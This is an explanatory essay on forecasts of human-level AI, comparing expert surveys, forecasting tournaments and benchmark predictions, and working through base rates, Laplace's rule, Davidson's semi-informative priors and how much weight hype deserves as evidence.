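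The survey asked when every occupation could be automated, and employers might take decades longer to do it. The gap therefore isn't explained by the point Sarma and colleagues make, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap between the two dates is so large. Perhaps people asked about "every task" picture a very capable computer, while people asked about "all occupations" think of particular jobs that seem impossible for a machine. Whatever the reason, respondents don't have a settled opinion about at least one of the two dates.

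Experts' forecasts also depend on whether they are asked for a year ("By what year is there a 50% chance?") or a probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). A consistent person would give the same forecast both ways, but people asked for a probability tend to give answers that imply later dates. For instance, a researcher might name 2045 as the year by which there is a 50% chance, but put the chance at 30% if asked about 2045 directly. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

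Surveys are better at measuring changes in forecasts than at establishing dates, because if AI Impacts asks the same question in the same way twice, most of the effect of the wording should be the same both times. The finding that researchers' forecasts moved about 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 is therefore fairly solid, and much more so than the 2047 date they arrived at.

### Forecasts made in 2026

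The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results is less likely to come from a change in who answered. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

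LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

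All of these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both groups gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On that reckoning, the chance of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

A remote-worker assistant should arrive earlier than LEAP's AGI, perhaps by many years. An AI could do a competent bookkeeper's job without surpassing nine in ten lawyers, engineers and editors, so LEAP's standard for ability is much higher. The panel may also take a while to agree that AGI exists. LEAP's standard is lower on cost, though, since few small firms would pay five times a bookkeeper's fee.

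Six months later, the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. As recently as August, even Kokotajlo, who predicted the earliest dates in the group, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

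What changed their minds most was METR's report that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which they took to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of projecting the date of a superhuman AI researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its judgment about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027.
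- Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their full model that matched the new speed-up gave a median of February 2027.

These results agree fairly well, but partly because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3-fold or as high as threefold. Workers' estimates call for particular caution, since the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. And if a model gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened, that is a reason to distrust its next forecast as well. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and could not reach firm conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

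The AI 2027 group has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Its April 2025 scenario had AI taking over all coding in 2027. By January 2026 the group expected this in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which cites The Guardian. The group moved its dates closer in April, and closer still in November. Its announcement of the delay suggests that it wasn't only seeking attention. But anyone planning around one of these dates can probably expect another revision soon.

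Other forecasters made similar changes in November. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also complained that many people were only now reacting to evidence available for months.

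| Who | When asked | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
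| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### Where the spread comes from

The dates in the table range from 2027 to 2098. Comparing forecasts that differ mainly in one respect gives a rough idea of how much that difference affects the predicted date.

The definition of human-level AI has the largest effect on the forecast date. The gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 56 in the 2024 one. The year of the survey has the next largest effect. Between the two surveys, researchers' median date for HLMI moved about 18 years nearer, and their date for the automation of all occupations moved 66 years nearer. Forecasts based on models have moved too. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how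 much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers would be able to afford it. Her estimates centred on the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own date to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The blog's current view is that the original date was about twenty years too late, though nobody can confirm that until human-level AI exists.

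The choice of respondents usually matters less. The forecasts of LEAP's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart, and those of the groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed were within ten years of one another. Published predictions by AGI researchers and other AI researchers differed more, by 18 years.

The widest disagreement in 2026 is between LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project, and their definitions make it harder to explain. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than LEAP's, which is AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional. Yet the project gives roughly even odds of reaching it more than twenty years before LEAP's date. Timing explains a little of the difference, because LEAP's panellists answered in the spring, before METR's report from inside Anthropic. After that report, Lifland's median for the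 superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. If LEAP's experts moved by the same three years, they would now say 2047.

About twenty years of the gap therefore remain, probably because of both who takes part and what they believe. People who join a project about imminent AI are likely to have thought it imminent already, while LEAP invites people with a wider range of views. But selection can't be the whole explanation. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

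Much of this disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. In 2023 Tom Davidson added that possibility to Cotra's model, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project expects a much stronger effect, in which automated researchers quickly build AI that can do nearly everything else. LEAP's experts seem to expect a long interval between AI that can do long software tasks and AGI. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI. Naam's figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is improving much more slowly on messy research than on tests, which supports the slower view, although METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic supports the faster one.

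## Forecasts that have come due

It is too early to say whether LEAP's experts or the AI Futures Project have the more accurate date for human-level AI. But people with each outlook have forecast what AI would do within a few months or years, and many of those dates have passed. Unlike most promises about assistants, these forecasts included a number and a rule for deciding who was right.

### A 2% chance of a gold medal

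The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and those with opposing views could try to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

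One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%.

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

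- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95
- Specialists: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25, and both groups did far worse than that. Their scores were close, although the specialists had given the event nearly four times as high a chance as the other group did.

One bad score doesn't show that someone forecasts badly, since a person who gives 43 unrelated events a 2.3% chance each should expect about one of them to happen. But the same people also gave low chances to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters gave these results chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the specialists gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across all four questions, the superforecasters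 gave an average of 9.7% to what happened and the specialists gave 24.6%. If each is treated as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier scores are about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists.

For comparison, *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average score of 0.146 for AI questions that had resolved in a 2019 tournament on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts. That average includes easy questions, so it isn't a fair benchmark for four surprises, but it shows how unusual scores like 0.82 are.

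### Hydrogen and the "no change" rule

The forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. The forecasts were further off for machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, which captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

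The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Someone who assumed in 2022 that forecasts in every field were overstated, because past ones had been, would have been right about hydrogen but badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. These rules suited many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that kept changing slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't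 beat the rule that extended the trend.

Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking forecasters' accuracy can identify "superforecasters" who substantially beat a baseline. A habit of doubting dramatic change probably helps superforecasters on most questions about world affairs, but it makes their forecasts worse when a benchmark score is climbing fast.

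The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. Those beliefs were about catastrophes, not when human-level AI will arrive, but the result is still a reason not to trust someone's forecast for 2050 because their forecast for 2025 was good.

### Fifty per cent on the last day

Forecasters had already underestimated AI on MATH before the tournament began. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created the benchmark, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best model then got 6.9% of the problems right. The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but the actual score was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they predicted 57% and the best model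 scored 68%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of image recognition that uses images altered to fool the model.

The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. If it had appeared a day later, the record at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked too optimistic. A forecast with a single deadline can therefore be badly misleading when progress comes in jumps.

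The deadline explains only part of the error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its track record and interest in AI. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that models would score above 50% on MATH by 2026, and they did so four years early. Steinhardt doesn't think his colleagues would have done better. He had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, and somebody told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

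In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023. This time the results fell well within his range on both benchmarks. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks him and the Metaculus crowd roughly level at the top, followed by the persuasion tournament's AI specialists, its superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. The ranking is partly provisional because the tournament had no questions about 2023, so he had to judge its 2024 forecasts against Metaculus forecasts at the time.

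Steinhardt suggests two reasons why experts did better than he had feared. Experts who register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't, and writing down a probability distribution takes more thought than making the hallway remarks he had relied on a year earlier. Some of the superforecasters' error came from being unaware of recent results. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, at around the time a model reached 50%.

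### People who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked its readers to forecast AI's progress that year. Epoch AI describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior people with some experience of AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. If hype distorts judgment, it should have distorted theirs more than most people's.

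| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer errands | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
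| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was close on most of these and clearly too high on only one, SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench it was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected labs to be slow to report high hacking scores because such scores would draw unwelcome attention.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement tended to be well below the final result, and those made after it somewhat above, so the median of all the forecasts was almost exactly right.

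Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so on the whole people knew how uncertain they were. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

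Part of that miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which dated from August 2024. By December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The respondents' forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times, which would have led to nearly $22 billion from the correct starting point. Even after this correction, some of the keenest believers in fast AI progress underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

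Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because one thinks the scores are weak evidence about jobs. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

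### AI 2027 against the calendar

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave a detailed story of how AI would develop as well as a few numbers. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later, so they didn't think it more likely than not that AGI would arrive by 2027. For example, AGI might have a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, and a 60% chance of arriving later. A story in which AGI arrives before its writers' median dates should usually turn out too fast.

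AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measurable progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a development the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three (24 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months). The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

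The group graded its own work, and the 65% depends on choices another grader might have made differently. It averaged by category because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%. METR's 80% time horizon grew slightly faster than in a central version of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error. The group also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

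An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September, and described them as late by weeks, not months. That description is a little generous, because the scenario was published in April and a month's delay is about a fifth of the time it had to cover.

The scenario predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as a "personal assistant" that could order a burrito or add up a budget, but that the agents would be unreliable and few people would use them. This was much closer to what happened than the promises OpenAI's executives made that January. People who expect human-level AI very soon can evidently still make sober forecasts about near-term products.

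Some of the gap has closed since the grading. One of the scenario's writers commented on the blog Second Thoughts that the labs' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations were about on trend. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to its own progress is five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic is right.

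### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP's forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was past the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as METR later found for the 50% horizon, it would have reached the experts' forecast in about two weeks.

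LEAP's experts did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. At the end of 2025, their median forecast was a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had solved three different problems between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but the experts had still expected a score of 33% to take five years.

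Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for underestimating AI progress. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that METR's 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March the best model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but her January forecast now looks better than her correction.

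She underestimated revenue again. Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed that by the end of November.

### Who was too slow, and about what

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned another set of forecasts from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved clearly and found that the errors differed by kind of question. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole were biased towards neither faster nor slower progress. Forecasters may also have slightly overestimated growth in economic measures such as the value of technology companies.

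Prieto saw a possible pattern in which AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effect on the world lags behind. His data end in June 2023, and the labs' revenue since then doesn't fit the pattern, because forecasters have underestimated it as badly as any test score. The pattern holds better for events that need many people to act. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of the year-ahead predictions it has made since 2018, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. In its breakdown of the predictions made up to 2024, it did well on what AI companies would do and poorly on investment and geopolitics. Many of the predictions it missed came true later than it expected. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

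Superforecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI benchmark scores would rise, and AI specialists underestimated it by less. People who already expected rapid progress were about right, and they predicted too much too soon mainly when they wrote a full schedule, as in *AI 2027*. The record on assistants is nearly the reverse, with promoters repeatedly naming dates that were too early. The promoters were selling products that had to work reliably for customers, whereas the forecasters in these contests were predicting the best score by any model, and most of them stood to gain only by being accurate.

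### Few questions, and not about jobs

The contests provide less evidence than their number suggests. Better language models raised all four AI scores in the persuasion tournament, so the outcomes weren't independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would have made the chance of all four about one in 32,000. It is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake, about how fast language models would improve, which affected all four forecasts. MATH and MMLU also appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the tournament, so those results partly repeat each other.

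Very few of the questions were about work that an employer would recognise as a job. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 come closest. She gave an 80% chance that by December an AI could organise a birthday party for about 20 children and adults, which meant finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering food and a cake within a budget. She gave a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding for 100 people.

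She scored these early, in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The wedding was clearly still out of reach. She thought the party should have been easy, since models seemed able to do every part of it, but she could find no example of one doing the whole thing. She asked two AI models whether it had happened. One answered that it probably had, without anybody documenting it, and the other that it probably had not. She leaned towards the second answer. In July, several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad; she had given an 80% chance that an AI would solve its hardest problem. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead of her forecasts and party planning only roughly on track.

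## How much weight each kind of claim deserves

Cotra gave a date and a probability in her forecast about her birthday party, so anyone can check it in January. Most people who say "this is hype" or "this is decades away" give neither. To weigh such a claim, a reader first has to restate it as a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. "This is hype" might become "no human-level assistant will arrive in the next ten years", and "decades away" has to mean at least twenty years. The reader can then start from a base rate, adjust it for each piece of evidence, and consider the resulting probability alongside what is at stake.

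### Which past cases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. People who call AI hype usually use hyped technologies as their reference class. But The Economist's estimate that a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through a boom and a slump and then reach wide use includes no dates, so it can't give a probability for the next ten years.

Another possible class is general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which changed work across the whole economy. They are rare. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) assumes that history contains two developments as transformative as AGI would be, and infers a yearly chance of AGI below 1 in 130. It defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, for no more money than a person would cost.

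Davidson, who wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a whole research field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. In the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, he acknowledges that his list of fast successes omits many failed projects. His conservative estimate is therefore a 25% chance of success within 100 years, and his optimistic one is 50% within 50 years. He also considers famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had been solving about 1 in 170 a year, but doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

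The narrowest class contains only attempts at human-level AI, and so far they have all failed.

### Seventy years without success

Researchers who have failed every year for 70 years still have some chance of succeeding next year. The simplest estimate of that chance, 0 out of 70, can't be right because the same reasoning would have ruled out every invention the year before it appeared.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a better rule, which he illustrated by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has always risen before. The rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *s* successes in *n* years, the chance of success next year is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), as if we had seen one success and one failure before we began counting.

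AI research is usually dated from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gives 70 years and no successes. The chance for the next year is therefore 1/72, or about 1.4%. To get the chance for the next ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

By this rule, the chance of success is 10/81, or 12%, over the next ten years and 20/91, or 22%, over the next 20. A forecast of "not in the next ten years" therefore starts with an 88% chance of being right, and "decades away" starts with a 78% chance.

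Davidson objects mainly that the rule is far too optimistic at the beginning. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The early figures also depend on the unit of time. Counting in months raises the ten-year chance in 1956 to 99%, and counting in two-year periods lowers it to 83%. The unit hardly matters after 70 years of failure (counting in months gives 12.5% for the next decade), but the early optimism still inflates the result.

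He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/*N*, taken from the reference classes. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next *k* years, after *n* years of failure, is:

*k* / (*N* + *n* − 1 + *k*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which gives a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years from 2026.

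| Reference class | Yearly chance | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hyped technologies | No date | No date |
| Technologies that transformed work | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% |
| Ambitious goals of a research field | 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 in the first year | 3–8%, after 70 years of failure |
| Attempts at human-level AI, by Laplace's rule | 1 in 72 now | 12% |

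The choice of reference class alone can change the answer more than fourfold, regardless of any evidence about AI systems. Sceptics and enthusiasts who argue about "the base rate" are often disagreeing about which of these rows to use.

Past failure also counts for less than people tend to think. If the chance of success was 1 in 300 at the start, 70 failures reduce it only to 1 in 370, because such a low starting chance already made a long wait likely. The absence of AGI so far therefore can't be the main reason to think it very unlikely soon. In Davidson's model, giving AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 requires believing that, before anyone had started on the problem, it looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

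### When research effort is growing

Counting each year as one attempt to build human-level AI gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson's alternative is to count a new attempt each time the total amount of research ever done on AI grows by 1%.

This would change nothing if AI research grew at the same pace as other fields, because he sets the chance per attempt to match the yearly figures for a typical field. He takes typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019. At that rate, the field makes about two and a half times as many attempts a year as a typical one.

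The extra attempts lower the estimate because researchers have already failed more often, but raise it because they will try more often in the coming decade. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, the second effect is much larger. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from about 4% to 8%, and the estimate for the ten years from 2026 rises from 2.6% to about 5%. With Laplace's starting chance of 50%, the two effects would almost cancel out.

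Davidson also counted 1% increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, which gave a central estimate of a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. He cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by then, a figure that labs passed long ago. He then combined the different counts, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and reached 8% by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives a chance of about 20% before 2100, read from his final distribution. LEAP's experts gave about twice that chance by 2050, so they must be relying heavily on evidence that his method leaves out.

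The semi-informative priors method ignores evidence about what AI can do and records only whether AGI exists, so it counts a year when AI couldn't hold a conversation as the same failure as a year when it completed one in six freelance projects. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but in 2026 it probably makes them too low. The method can't supply a date, but it does show that a 10% chance of AGI within a decade doesn't require extraordinary assumptions. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* therefore went too far in calling it useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI is or give it a sensible probability.

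A remote-worker assistant should also be more likely than these figures suggest, since Davidson's AGI, like LEAP's, has to meet a much higher standard.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose a reader estimates a 20% chance that a remote-worker assistant will arrive within ten years, then notices that companies are promoting AI everywhere. How much should this change her estimate?

The weight that evidence deserves depends on its *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that heavy promotion would occur in 95% of worlds where a human-level assistant arrives within ten years and in 60% of worlds where it doesn't. If the assistant arrives in 200 of 1,000 worlds, 190 of those have heavy promotion, and so do 480 of the other 800. The assistant therefore arrives in 190 of the 670 worlds with heavy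 promotion, so the promotion raises its estimated chance of arriving from 20% to 28%.

Now suppose that independent testers find that AI can close a small firm's monthly accounts without help, and that this result is four times as likely if the assistant arrives within ten years (80%) as if it doesn't (20%). The result would occur in 152 of the 190 worlds where the assistant arrives and 96 of the 480 where it doesn't. Her estimate would rise to 152 out of 248, or 61%, a much larger change than the advertising produced.

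A quicker way is to use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The 20% becomes odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 95/60 and then by 4 gives odds of about 1.58, which is 61% again. This works only if each piece of evidence is new. If the advertisements merely quote the test, only the test should count.

Different invented figures show when hype should raise an estimate, leave it alone or lower it:

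| Heavy promotion if the assistant arrives | Heavy promotion if it doesn't | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 28% |
| 95% | 95% | 20% |
| 60% | 80% | 16% |

Hype carries no information if people would promote a technology just as hard whether or not it would succeed, and Funk's list of people who profit from hype suggests that this is often close to the truth. A reader who let advertisements raise her estimate from 20% to 28% should return to 20%, but she has no reason to drop to 10%, as people often do when they "discount" hype.

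Hype counts against a claim only if it is more common when the claim is false. That can happen when a company promotes a product instead of demonstrating it. A company with a working AI bookkeeper could let a few hundred firms try it for a month. If a company instead holds a grand launch, refuses trials, and gives no date, the launch is evidence that its product isn't ready. But it is weak evidence about what a competitor will have in eight years.

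The same test applies to people who dismiss everything. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander (2022) describes experts who always say that a new technology won't change everything. They are nearly always right, but a rock with that sentence painted on it would be right just as often. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz retells one of Alexander's examples, in which a guard at a pillow shop learns to assume that every noise is the wind. The guard may go his whole career without meeting a robber, but his assumption can't help the owner on the night a robber comes. If a columnist has called every technology since 2005 hype, her verdict on AI has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Her good record only reflects the base rate, which the reader has already counted.

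### Other people's failed forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy and asked whether the patterns in them should change our views today. They should, but only to the extent that today's forecasters share the causes of the earlier mistakes.

Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. He had seen a few early programs solve problems and assumed the rest would follow. His failure is a good reason to distrust someone who watches an impressive demonstration in 2026 and concludes that AI will replace office workers. It is a much weaker reason to distrust METR, which measures progress over hundreds of tasks. METR's trend could still break, but not because it was based on a few examples.

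Some causes of error affect forecasts based on demonstrations and forecasts based on graphs alike. For example, people who work on a technology may want it to arrive during their own careers. Past failures should therefore count somewhat against any forecast of imminent success. They should count most when the same people used the same method, so the AI Futures Project's recent failure to foresee its own evidence matters more than Simon's predictions.

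A more recent failed forecast concerned the Human Genome Project. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer recalls that the smartest people in the world expected the project to transform human life, and he calls its consequences notoriously underwhelming. The project did deliver the genome, but the forecast of what doctors would be able to do with it was wrong. The case is therefore a reason not to assume that a remarkable AI would quickly cure diseases or remake the economy, but it has little bearing on whether researchers can build one.

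### Who gains from the claim

A lab that needs investors has a reason to say that human-level AI is close. deBoer complains that technology podcasts interview chief executives and academics who stand to make money if AI seems valuable. He is right to want those interests declared. They don't make a claim false, but they make people likely to say it whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 and the claim is weaker evidence.

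Incentives do more damage when the seller can also shape the evidence. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases. OpenAI paid for the development of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard but released a substantially different one. Evidence therefore deserves more weight when the speaker would have struggled to produce it if the claim were false. Thousands of firms renewing expensive contracts is stronger evidence than a confident speech, because those renewals would be much harder to get if the software didn't work.

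Critics have incentives too. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about advanced AI, describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He thinks they were mainly saying what a sober scientist is supposed to say, and getting "predictable applause" for it. He can't know their motives, and he has a position to defend. Still, a writer whose subscribers pay to hear that AI is a fraud would find it as hard to change her mind as a chief executive would.

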